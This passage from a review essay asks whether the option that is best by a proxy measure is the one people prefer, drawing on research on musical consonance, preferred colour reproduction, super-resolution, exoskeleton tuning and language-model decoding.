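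Interference cannot explain everything. When Marjieh and colleagues tested pure tones over the full range of 15 semitones, ratings peaked at the fifth and the octave, where the interference model predicted no peaks. When they removed only the third harmonic from a five-harmonic tone, the peak at the minor third disappeared, as predicted by the harmonicity model but not the interference model. Removing the other upper harmonics also eliminated the peak at the fourth, which neither model predicted.

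The interference model also failed when Marjieh and colleagues weakened the upper harmonics without removing them. It predicted a much flatter curve, since quieter harmonics should interfere less. The 322 participants found the softened tones more pleasant overall, but the peaks and dips remained. Marjieh and colleagues therefore revised the model to give quiet harmonics more weight.

Experiments that send the two notes to separate ears also suggest that both mechanisms matter. According to McBride, studies consistently found stronger responses when both ears heard both notes than when each ear heard only one, which suggests that roughness contributes. But people still had clear preferences when the notes were separated and there was almost no roughness.

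### Differences between listeners

In one of the few studies of individual differences, McDermott, Lehr and Oxenham (2010) tested more than 250 people. Listeners generally preferred harmonic sounds and sounds without beats, but only the preference for harmonic sounds correlated with how strongly a person preferred consonant chords. This favours harmonicity as the source of consonance, though McBride cautions that the study used few sounds to measure the dislike of roughness. In another experiment he reviews, some people disliked fluctuating tones most at about 40 fluctuations a second, while others' dislike kept increasing up to the highest rate tested, 250 a second, so a single interference curve cannot describe both groups.

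Musical experience also has some effect. When Marjieh and colleagues split their participants at two years of experience, the two groups had broadly similar preferences, but the more experienced group's preferences were more pronounced.

The strongest challenge to a universal preference comes from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In 2016, McDermott and colleagues reported that Tsimane' listeners disliked rough sounds but did not prefer the intervals that Westerners consider consonant. In *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025) tested whether contact with global culture makes a difference. They scored 107 villagers on 16 questions about topics such as schooling, phones, trade and church music, then divided them into two groups at the median score.

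The more integrated half slightly preferred consonant intervals (p = 0.03), and the other half had no detectable preference (p = 0.32). The difference between the halves was not significant (p = 0.31), so this comparison alone doesn't show that contact matters. The evidence from single tones is better, because only the more integrated half significantly preferred harmonic tones to inharmonic ones, and the difference between the halves was significant (p = 0.0003). Tsimane' who had moved to a nearby town also preferred consonant intervals, and people in Boston and in Bolivia's largest city preferred them even more strongly.

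Both halves disliked roughness to about the same degree, so the dislike of fast beats seems widespread. The liking for harmonicity seems to depend at least partly on experience, but the researchers did not choose who had contact with towns and could not identify which experiences mattered. They also did not test intervals slightly wider or narrower than an octave, so nobody knows whether the Tsimane' enjoy slow beats.

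Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because Western music is now familiar almost everywhere. In a 2025 study of ten countries by Lee and colleagues, which McBride discusses, ratings from different countries correlated at about 0.7 on average. Ratings from Germany and the United States correlated at 0.93, but those from Mexico and India correlated at −0.03, and Mexican participants rated the tritone (6 semitones) as more pleasant than the fifth. Even with roughly 300 to 500 people per country, two halves of the same country's data often agreed poorly, so some of the apparent differences between countries may be noise.

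People can also agree about what an interval sounds like without liking it equally. In *Consonance Shapes the Multisensory and Emotional Mappings of Musical Intervals* (2026), 146 English speakers and 64 Mandarin speakers matched intervals to tastes, textures, shapes and emotions in much the same way. Both groups rated consonant intervals as sweeter, smoother and warmer than dissonant ones, but these ratings don't show which tuning either group would choose.

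## Do viewers prefer the most faithful picture?

A photograph has an original, so the best version would seem to be the one closest to it. On this view, the reward is accuracy, which is highest when there is no error.

To measure error, colour scientists often use a system called CIELAB. It describes a colour by its lightness (L*), its position between green and red (a*) and its position between blue and yellow (b*). The distance from grey, √(a*² + b*²), is the chroma, roughly how vivid the colour looks, and the direction from grey gives the hue. The error between two colours is

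ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²).

People can barely see a color difference (ΔE) of 1. *Simple tone curves* (Bennett and Finlayson, 2026) treats an average ΔE below 3 between two versions of a whole photograph as almost invisible.

Accuracy can mean more than one thing, however. Zeng (2011), in *Preferred Skin Colour Reproduction*, describes the colour scientist Robert Hunt's classification. A colorimetric copy matches the scene's measured colours relative to white. An equivalent copy looks the way the scene looked, even if the viewing conditions differ. The two differ because colours seem more vivid in bright light, so a colorimetric copy of a sunlit garden looks dull on a dim screen. Someone who asks for more chroma than the colorimetric copy has may only want the garden to look as it did when they saw it. Hunt reserved the term "preferred colour reproduction" for pictures that depart from the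 original's appearance in order to please.

### Portraits, skies and lawns

In *Quality of Color Reproduction* (1951), David MacAdam argued that the best reproduction depends on the limits of the process and on human judgement, so researchers would probably have to find it separately for each process. He varied the colour balance of a young woman's portrait in small steps and asked judges to accept or reject each print. According to Zeng, 83% accepted the most popular print, in which her forehead was slightly yellower than in life. The shift is about 5 CIELAB units, almost all in hue, if her skin was of medium lightness and the judges' eyes had adapted to the lighting MacAdam assumed. The true colour was noticeably different from the colours that at least half the judges accepted, which suggests that most would have rejected an exact match.

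In 1959 C. L. Sanders used real objects instead of prints. Observers looked at faces, hands, tea, butter, raw steak and potato chips in a booth with adjustable coloured lighting, and rated each colour from "good" to "unsatisfactory". Zeng reports that observers preferred faces more saturated and butter considerably paler than in reality, with no significant difference for the other foods. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *A study of preferred and natural memory colours across different ethnic groups*, say the experiment showed a difference only for butter. Like Zeng, Naude (1963) reports in *An Investigation of Colour Rendering Preferences by Means of Synthetic Spectra* that the preferred skin colour differed from the natural one.

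C. J. Bartleson's proposed explanation was that people compare a photograph with their memory of similar things, because they seldom have the scene in front of them. In 1959 he had ten people with technical knowledge of colour photography compare 12 prints of a woman's portrait in pairs. The skin in the print they judged best matched the average remembered skin colour, which was yellower and more vivid than real skin. The next year he named ten familiar things to 50 observers and asked them to pick the closest match to each from 931 colour patches. They remembered skin as yellower, grass as more blue-green, and the sky as more vivid and closer to cyan than they really are.

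If people want pictures to match their memories, a designer could optimise for remembered colour instead of accuracy. Bartleson and Bray tested this idea in 1962, changing only the skin, sky or grass in each set of prints. For skin, 11 experienced observers ranked 19 prints, and their favourites again clustered around the remembered colour. But when 20 observers judged sky and grass, they preferred hues close to the real ones, so remembered colour was a poor guide to their preferences.

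The prints of that period could not show very vivid colours, which may have kept the preferred chroma artificially low. Hunt, Pitt and Winter repeated the work in 1974 with newer materials. Observers judged prints and projected slides in which only the sky, the grass or a Caucasian person's skin varied. In prints, they preferred a sky more vivid than the average real sky. They liked grass and skin to be about as vivid as in life but slightly yellower. In slides, the preferred colours were much more orange, because the viewers' eyes had adapted to the projector's light.

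### Why studies disagree about the peak

Zeng and Luo (2010), in *Colour and Tolerance of Preferred Skin Colours*, conclude that studies consistently find a difference between preferred and actual skin colour but disagree about which colour people prefer. Zeng's thesis makes the disagreement visible by converting earlier results to CIELAB. Sanger and colleagues had five Japanese observers rate prints, Kuang and colleagues had 48 people of mixed backgrounds choose among versions on a monitor, and Parker and colleagues studied television pictures. For Caucasian skin, the preferred colours work out as follows, with a hue angle of 0° for a slightly bluish red and 90° for yellow:

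| Study | What people judged | Chroma | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, 1959 | real faces | 41 | 57° |
| Sanger and colleagues, 1994 | prints | 14 | 55° |
| Kuang and colleagues, 2005 | monitor | 48 | 53° |
| Parker and colleagues, 2006 | television | 28 | 58° |
| Zeng, first experiment | monitor | 29 | 49° |

The hues lie within 10 degrees of one another, but the highest chroma is more than three times the lowest. Some of this spread may come from the conversion, since Zeng had to assume a lightness for studies that had not recorded one, and sometimes had to assume the white that viewers had adapted to. The studies also used different faces, observers and equipment.

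Zeng's experiments show how much the peak varies even when these things stay the same. In the first, 19 Hewlett-Packard employees compared nine versions of each of 12 photographs, making 8,208 choices. The average preferred skin colour had a chroma of 31.6 and a hue angle of 49°. For individual photographs, the preferred chroma ranged from 25.9 to 34.7, while the hue angle stayed between 45.6° and 50.7°. The observers also differed from one another more in chroma than in hue. A camera maker could therefore choose one hue for skin with some confidence, but no single chroma would suit every picture.

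The method of estimating the peak adds some uncertainty. Zeng averaged the skin colours of the nine versions, giving more weight to those with higher preference scores. Such an average always falls within the range of colours shown and tends towards the middle, so the choice of range could bias the estimate. A second experiment used 12 new photographs and more closely spaced colours, and Zeng's final estimate was close to the first. But the new colours were centred on the first estimate, so the averaging would tend to reproduce it, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

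The gap between the preferred picture and the accurate one also depends on the sitter. In 1997 Yano and Hashimoto lit three Japanese women with 40 different colours of light and asked 21 other Japanese women to rate their complexions. The complexions the raters preferred for the three women were more alike than the women's real complexions. If viewers want much the same colour for everyone, an accurate picture will be close to what they prefer for one person and far from it for another, so no fixed correction will suit both.

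In that study, people preferred skin slightly redder than in life, whereas the early studies of Caucasian portraits found a preference for yellower skin. Topfer and colleagues (2006) found that people in India and China preferred redder and less saturated skin than was preferred in Caucasian portraits. The observers' background seems to matter less. Kuang and colleagues found no significant difference between ethnic groups of observers, and in Zeng's later experiments East Asian observers preferred only slightly less vivid skin than African and Caucasian observers did.

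### Lamps that flatter

The colour rendering index applies the accuracy theory to lighting. Engineers calculate it by working out how eight standard colour samples would look under a lamp and under a reference light of the same colour temperature. For warm lamps, the reference is a black body, an ideal glowing object whose spectrum resembles that of a tungsten bulb. Each sample scores 100 minus 4.6 times its colour shift, measured in an older colour space than CIELAB, and the index is the average of the eight scores. A shift of 5 units lowers a sample's score by 23 points, whether the colour becomes duller or more vivid.

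Naude tested whether people like the reference light best. At a University of Cape Town exhibition in 1961, 1,300 visitors judged the faces of 41 volunteers under seven mixtures of light from five slide projectors. All the mixtures made white paper look as it did under a black body at 2,850 K, but they contained different amounts of red and yellow light. They ranged from mixtures strongest in yellow, like the efficient fluorescent lamps of the time, to mixtures with almost no yellow. Each visitor compared three of the lights in pairs, saw every pair in both orders, and chose the light that made the volunteer look more attractive.

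Visitors widely preferred a light with more red relative to yellow than a black body gives off. White looked the same under every light, so they were responding to the faces rather than to a warmer or cooler light. Sanders's coloured booth made those two effects harder to separate. But the visitors saw each light for only two or three seconds, so the experiment doesn't show which one they would want in their living rooms.

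Later experiments measured how much extra chroma people prefer. Yoshi Ohno and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2015 that 20 people in a furnished room liked lighting best when it raised chroma by about 5 CIELAB units. The strictest category for preferred lighting in the Illuminating Engineering Society's 2020 guidance allows reds to have between 1% less and 15% more chroma than under the reference light. It also requires a fidelity score of at least 78 out of 100, so lighting cannot qualify through extra vividness alone.

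### Why the smallest average error is a blur

With skin and lamps, an accurate version is available, but people often prefer another one. Super-resolution poses a different problem, because a program that enlarges a small image has to fill in detail the image does not contain and so cannot recover the accurate version. Developers long trained such programs to minimise the average squared difference between each output pixel and the corresponding pixel of the original full-size image.

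Suppose a program is enlarging a small image in which one grey pixel stands for two pixels of the original, one black (0) and one white (1), in an unknown order. If the program outputs black then white, it is right half the time, with no error, and wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1 for each pixel, so the average is 0.5. If it makes both pixels mid-grey (0.5), each is always wrong by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. The grey pair therefore scores best, although the original could not have contained it. Across a whole picture, this kind of averaging blurs hair, grass and fabric.

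In 2017 Christian Ledig and colleagues asked 26 people to rate enlarged photographs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They had trained one network to minimise squared error. They trained another, called SRGAN, to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs and that had similar features to the original. On a standard set of 100 photographs enlarged four times, the results were as follows. The middle column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as squared error falls:

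| Version | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| Network trained on squared error | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | no error | 4.46 |

SRGAN's pictures had about 75% more squared error than the other network's, and more than those made by simple interpolation, but people rated them much higher and the originals higher still. Zero error was therefore a good target in this test, and squared error was a poor guide only when choosing among imperfect pictures.

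### Trading accuracy for realism

A better network cannot remove this conflict entirely. In 2018 Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved that, when the input leaves the original uncertain, a program can reduce its average error past a certain limit only by making its outputs as a group less like real images. This is called the perception–distortion trade-off, where "distortion" is the average error and "perception" is the statistical distance between the program's outputs and real images.

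The two-pixel example shows how it works. Let the program choose at random which pixel to darken, and let c be the contrast between the two, from 0 for a grey pair to 1 for black and white. The average squared error is then 0.25 + c²/4, and each pixel is (1 − c)/2 away from the nearest real pair:

| Contrast c | Average squared error | Distance from a real pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
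| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Complete realism doubles the error here, and Blau and Michaeli showed that it never has to more than double the squared error. The first improvements add little error, since removing half of the distance adds only a quarter of the extra error. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir proved in 2021 that the trade-off has this quadratic shape in general, for squared error and one common measure of distance between distributions. More recent methods use the result directly. In one that Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad published in 2025, a network first predicts the blurred image with the least error, and a second step moves it towards realistic images while changing it as little as possible.

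Realism is still a proxy for what people like. Zeng describes experiments from 2006 in which Koh and colleagues asked people to rate digital videos for naturalness and for preference. Both ratings usually peaked at a higher chroma than the original's, and preference peaked at a higher chroma than naturalness. An image generator whose outputs were statistically identical to real pictures could therefore miss the preference peak, which is one reason developers also use reward models fitted to people's choices.

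### Expert edits and simpler copies

Photographers deliberately depart from accuracy when they edit a picture. One of their main tools is the tone curve, which maps each brightness in the original to a new one. Bennett and Finlayson asked whether viewers gain anything from complicated curves. They call a curve simple if it always rises and has at most one inflection point, where it switches between bending upwards and bending downwards. For example, an S-shaped curve, which increases contrast in the middle tones, is simple.

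The study started with 25,000 edits by five experts, who had each adjusted 5,000 photographs. About 30% of the curves were wiggly. For each one, a program found the simple curve with the smallest squared difference from the expert's, keeping the same darkest and lightest values. For at least 99% of each expert's edits, the resulting picture differed from the expert's version by an average ΔE of about 1 or less, which viewers could hardly have noticed.

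The preference test therefore drew 16 of its 24 photographs from the 1% with the largest differences. Eight observers compared four versions of each photograph, two at a time: the unedited input, the expert's edit, and two simple approximations of it, one fitted to ordinary lightness and the other to its logarithm. Each person made 288 choices. The observers clearly preferred all three edits to the input. The logarithmic version scored slightly higher than the expert's and the ordinary one slightly lower, but the confidence intervals of all three overlapped. Bennett and Finlayson conclude that people slightly preferred the logarithmic curves, but these data are too weak to establish that.

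Two of the photographs show why distance from the expert's edit is a poor guide to preference. The ordinary simple curve changed them by almost the same amount (an average ΔE of 3.12 and 3.13). On Thurstone's preference scale, the simple version of the first photograph scored 0.40 higher than the expert's. The simple version of the second scored 0.63 lower, apparently because it made the foreground too dark. These scores imply that about 61% of people would choose the simple version for the first photograph, but only about 34% for the second. Both percentages are rough, because observers compared each pair of versions only 16 times per photograph.

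## Do people prefer the machine setting that saves them most energy?

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable device with motors that help the legs move. Its designer must decide how hard each motor pushes and when in the stride, and usually looks for the settings that minimize the energy the wearer uses to walk, called metabolic cost. Metabolic cost became the field's standard measure because it is intuitive and, unlike comfort or preference, researchers can measure it objectively, according to *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022).

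### Measuring cost from breath

Muscles use oxygen to release energy and produce carbon dioxide, so participants walk in a mask that measures both gases. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, calculate the cost as

P = (0.278 · oxygen used + 0.075 · carbon dioxide produced) / body mass,

with the gases in millilitres per minute, mass in kilograms and P in watts per kilogram. A 70-kilogram person who uses 1,000 ml of oxygen and produces 850 ml of carbon dioxide per minute has a cost of about 4.9 W/kg. Researchers then subtract the cost of standing still. If that is 1.5 W/kg, walking itself costs 3.4.

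Each setting takes minutes to test because breathing responds slowly to a change of setting. Measured energy use approaches its new level with a time constant of about 42 seconds, so 76% of the change has appeared after one minute and 94% after two.

In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a program tries several settings on a person, measures how much energy the person uses with each, uses the results to choose the next settings, and repeats. This can work well, but it is slow. In *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction* (Miller, Tan and colleagues, 2022), three runners completed seven or eight sessions, each with about an hour of optimisation. With the strongest assistance, the runners used 24.8% less energy than with the motors off.

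### Why preference might follow cost

People walking unaided tend to settle near the gait that uses the least energy. Medrano and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Donelan and colleagues in which people chose the step width that minimised their energy use. In 2015, Selinger and colleagues used a knee exoskeleton to make people's normal gait require more energy, and participants switched to an unusual gait that required less. People adjust their gait in this way even when the saving is only about 5%.

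These experiments recorded how people walked, not what they said they liked. If people's bodies find the gait that uses the least energy, people might also like the machine setting that saves them the most. But walkers also accept using more energy to save time or to avoid tiring particular muscles, according to *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

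### A direct test at the hip

*Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, the 2017 study that found no link between preference and energy saving, tested ten people wearing a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. They walked for 10 minutes in each of nine conditions, in random order. The device helped with hip extension, which moves the thigh backwards, in four conditions and with hip flexion, which swings the thigh forwards, in another four. Within each group of four, the start of the assistance varied in steps of 10% of the stride. In the ninth condition, the device was unpowered. In each condition after the first, participants nodded or shook their heads to show whether they preferred it to the one before.

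The best extension timing reduced average energy use by 8.4% compared with the unpowered device, and the best flexion timing by 6.1%. Preference was not significantly related to energy use (p = 0.752). People tended to prefer the powered conditions, which usually did save them energy, to the unpowered one. But nine of the ten people preferred flexion to extension, although extension tended to save more energy.

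That last conflict is small. Averaged over participants and timings, the published rates of energy use are 3.88 W/kg for extension and 3.92 W/kg for flexion, a difference of about 1%. Four of the ten people used less energy at their most efficient flexion timing than at their most efficient extension timing. Someone who chose flexion therefore used little extra energy, if any.

The experiment also had just 80 comparisons, because nine conditions give eight per person. With a random order, only about 27 would be between two timings of the same kind of assistance. The result is good evidence that a few yes-or-no answers won't find the timing that saves a person the most energy, but it can't rule out a weak link between preference and energy use.

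### People return to the settings they like

Perhaps preference didn't follow energy use because people had no stable preferences. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) tested this in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* with 24 people wearing ankle exoskeletons, half of whom had no prior knowledge of the technology. Participants used the adjustment method to control how strong the assistance was and when it peaked. Their touch screen showed only a blank grid, so they had to rely on how the device felt, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

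Participants took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference. When they repeated the task, their choices had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres in strength and 1.5% of the stride in timing. Preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across participants, far more than this variation, so people clearly differed in how much help they wanted. Preferred timing ranged only from 54.1% to 59.2% of the stride, and random variation could account for much of that range.

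Preferences also changed with experience. Beginners chose stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and knowledgeable users chose stronger assistance than beginners. A designer might therefore need to measure a beginner's preference again later. The study did not evaluate metabolic cost, so it doesn't show whether the preferred settings saved energy.

### Tuning four timings by feel

Schäfer and colleagues measured both preference and energy use. Eleven people who had never used an exoskeleton adjusted a hip device with a thumbstick while walking on a treadmill. They controlled when the assistance switched to extension, when extension peaked, when the assistance switched to flexion, and when flexion peaked, while the maximum force stayed the same. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and the timings they chose differed between people by up to 22.5% of the stride.

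Participants used 16.6% less energy with their preferred settings than with the device unpowered. The saving ranged from 12.2% to 21.6% across participants. Schäfer and colleagues estimate an average saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the device, after allowing for the energy needed to carry its weight.

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports large energy savings from settings chosen by preference. Participants repeatedly chose between two settings while a program adjusted six features of the assistance. After 20 rounds, the chosen settings reduced metabolic energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking.

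These savings show that people can find useful settings by feel, but not that they find the ones that save the most energy. In the 2017 experiment, all eight powered timings saved energy on average, so a randomly chosen timing would have too. Schäfer and colleagues also told participants to find their preferred setting "that reduces walking effort". This instruction combines preference with saving effort, so it may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would have.

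### When the cost curve is flat

Schäfer and colleagues moved one timing at a time from its preferred value, making it earlier or later by 4% or 8% of the stride. None of the four timings significantly affected energy use. In 14 of the 16 altered conditions, the average saving was statistically equivalent to the saving at the preferred setting, meaning the difference was probably less than 5 percentage points. That margin is nearly a third of the 16.6% saving, so the test doesn't rule out differences that a designer might care about.

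Other experiments have found flat curves. An and colleagues delayed a hip exoskeleton's assistance by 40 to 320 milliseconds and found no significant effect on eight people's metabolic energy use (p = 0.743). In *Neuromechanics and Energetics of Walking With an Ankle Exoskeleton*, nine people's energy use did not change significantly with the strength or delay of the controller's response.

As with flat preference curves, small errors can move the apparent optimum a long way, which makes displacement hard to interpret. In the 2017 experiment, assistance starting at 50% of the stride gave the lowest average energy use of the flexion timings tested, a saving of 6.1%. A parabola fitted to the same data had its minimum at 40.2%, with a saving of 6.2%. Someone who preferred 50% would be exactly at the optimum by one estimate and about a tenth of a stride away by the other, even though the two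 estimated savings are nearly equal.

Schäfer and colleagues did not locate each person's metabolic optimum, so they could not measure how far it was from the setting that person preferred. Testing every combination of five values for each of four timings would have taken about 47 hours of walking, at 4.5 minutes for each of the 625 settings. Human-in-the-loop optimisation would have needed far fewer settings but would still have added another long procedure to the four 32.5-minute sessions that participants completed.

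Even a clear minimum in energy use at the preferred settings would not have proved that each participant preferred the setting that saved them the most energy, because pooling can mislead here too. If half of the participants preferred a timing 8% of the stride too early and the other half preferred one 8% too late, the errors could cancel in the group average.

Schäfer and colleagues instead compared their participants' average preferences with optima from earlier studies that had minimised metabolic cost in other people. All timings are percentages of the stride after the heel lands:

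| Event | Starting setting | Average preference | Ding (extension only) or Kim (flexion only) | Franks (both together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to extension | 95 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Extension peak | 25 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| Switch to flexion | 50 | 44.2 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| Flexion peak | 70 | 68.1 | 75.3 | 65.9 |

The published optima differ by up to 10.9 points, so there is no single optimum to compare people's preferences with. Only the switch to flexion stands out, because people preferred it later than both optima. They may have liked the later timing, but everyone started at 50%, so some may have stopped adjusting before they reached the timing that uses the least energy.

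### Can people feel the saving?

The 2017 paper offers two explanations for its result. Participants may have been unable to sense how much energy they were using, or they may have cared about other things, such as stability and comfort. Medrano and colleagues tested the first explanation. Ten people walked in ankle exoskeletons whose assistance changed every two minutes, and after each change they indicated whether their exertion had increased. Most gave about 100 answers.

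On average, metabolic rate had to change by 22.7% before people judged the direction correctly 75% of the time. Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%. The exoskeletons that Medrano and colleagues reviewed had reduced metabolic rate by about 9.6% on average, a change a typical wearer would identify correctly only 61% of the time. Elliott Rouse, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023) that people are "very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate" and that his field overemphasises it.

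This threshold explains much of why the 2017 experiment found no link between preference and energy use. Only one of the ten participants had any two powered conditions in which their energy use differed by more than 22.7%. By the formula for head-to-head tests, detecting a 61–39 split would take about 160 independent comparisons, twice as many as the experiment had. The experiment could therefore have produced the same result even if its participants had wanted only to save energy.

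People can find an efficient gait without noticing a saving of this size. Medrano and colleagues suggest that the nervous system may use signals that people can't consciously report. The trials were also short, and a saving that is hard to feel after two minutes might become obvious after an hour.

But insensitivity to energy use can't be the whole explanation, because it would make people's choices random. If the ten participants in the 2017 experiment had been guessing, nine or more would have favoured the same kind of assistance only about 2% of the time. Ingraham and colleagues' participants also returned to similar settings without seeing what they were adjusting. People were evidently responding to something they could feel, though it may not have been energy use.

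Discomfort is a plausible reason people might not prefer the setting that saves them most energy. In pilot tests by An and colleagues, people walking on level ground reported discomfort when the delay exceeded 320 milliseconds. In the main experiment, a 320-millisecond delay still significantly reduced the energy people used to walk on level ground, compared with zero assistance. Energy measurements alone would therefore have given a designer little warning that longer delays would be uncomfortable.

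Assistance can also make people feel less in control. Schäfer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as whether the exoskeleton moved as they wanted. The average score fell from 0.80 out of 1 with the device unpowered to 0.49 with the preferred assistance. The researchers did not collect this score at other powered settings, so we can't tell whether participants chose timings that preserved their sense of control.

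Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, tried to capture all these considerations in a price. During uphill walks, 16 people repeatedly bid the payment they wanted for walking another two minutes. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, which gave people a reason to bid honestly. Among the ten people included in the comparisons with an unpowered device, the assistance alone added 33.8% in value, but wearing the device took away 31.8%. Across all 16, the powered exoskeleton was worth 5.8% more than walking without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carrying the device also takes energy, so these prices don't separate the value of comfort from that of reduced effort.

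## Is the most probable text the text people prefer?

A language model gives every possible text a probability. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, and researchers usually add up the logarithms instead:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

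Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters to make a large body of human writing as probable as possible. It therefore seemed reasonable to measure quality by probability and look for the most probable text, called the mode. This proxy is fitted to what people wrote, not to what they chose in comparisons. It has some merit because models generally give well-formed text high scores, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) agree in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.

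### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy search picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.18, although the most probable text starting with B has probability 0.36.

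Beam search keeps the n most probable partial texts at each step, so a beam of two would find the more probable text here. It can still miss the most probable text when texts are longer, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and it almost never produces the most probable text. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the leading word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, so the chance of drawing the leading word 20 times in a row is about one in 8.6 million. Developers often restrict the draw, for instance with nucleus sampling, which uses only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to some total, such as 0.95.

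### When the best translation is no translation

If a translation program produces a bad sentence, either the model gave that sentence a high probability or the search failed to find a more probable one. To separate these causes, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation (the mode). Each added token lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

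They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. BLEU, in the last column, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one:

| Search method | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences, and for 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned model. People would prefer almost any translation to none. Beam search worked only because it failed to find the optimum, and with very wide beams the translations became too short and BLEU fell. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, puts the best beam size for one such model at 10.

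A small example shows why long outputs lose. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending immediately, and 0.6 to each token of its best full translation, including the marker that ends it:

| Tokens in the full translation | Its probability | Probability of the empty string |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

For translations of 14 tokens or more, the empty string is the mode, even though sampling from this model would produce it only once in a thousand attempts. At each step, the other 40% of the probability goes to alternative wordings, many of them just as good, and a long sentence has so many good translations that each gets only a tiny share.

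*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a real example from translating a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty string had a log probability of −7.91, while the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60. If these are natural logarithms, the empty string was about five times as probable as that translation, although its probability was only about one in 2,700.

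### Loops in longer text

Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended writing, which gives a writer more freedom than translation does. They had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower perplexity means more probable text.

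| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Loops persisted because each repetition of a phrase made another more probable. Unrestricted sampling avoided loops but often produced incoherent text, because there are thousands of unlikely tokens and the chance of drawing one of them is considerable.

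The table reports text statistics, not how much people liked the text. Holtzman and colleagues collected human ratings of how typical a text seemed, but combined them with model probabilities into a single score that also rewards diversity. Nucleus sampling scored highest, at 0.97. This is evidence that its output as a whole resembled human writing, but it doesn't show how much readers liked each passage.

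### Where ratings stop rising

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) directly measured how human ratings of text relate to its probability. They had GPT-2 Large write 30-token continuations of the first 20 words of news articles. They then picked 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities, and crowdworkers rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

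Average ratings rose with log probability up to −58.09, an average probability of about 14% per token, and then fell. Among the paper's examples, a continuation at −229 is nonsense, one at −74 reads like ordinary sports reporting, and one at −14 mostly repeats the article's opening.

The position of the turn is less certain than two decimal places suggest, because each of the 20 or so points on the curve averages only five continuations. The paper's more than 38,000 paired ratings come from a separate comparison of search and sampling methods, where agreement between raters was low (a kappa of about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The turn also varied with the prompt. For some prompts, nearly all random samples were less probable than the cut-off, but for others almost half were more probable.

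Both studies used the same model, so their results can be roughly compared. At the perplexities Holtzman and colleagues measured, 30 tokens of human writing would have a log probability of about −75, and 30 tokens of greedy text would have about −12. Raters' liking therefore peaked at text somewhat more probable than human writing, and human writing was much closer to that peak than the proxy optimum was.

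Probability also does not by itself determine how much people like a text. When Zhang and colleagues paired texts of equal probability, raters clearly preferred texts sampled with a moderate bias towards likely tokens at each step over texts from unrestricted sampling. A method that favoured texts with high overall probability, but discarded any above the turning point, did worse than every other method tested at the same level of diversity.

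### Length, information or faulty training?

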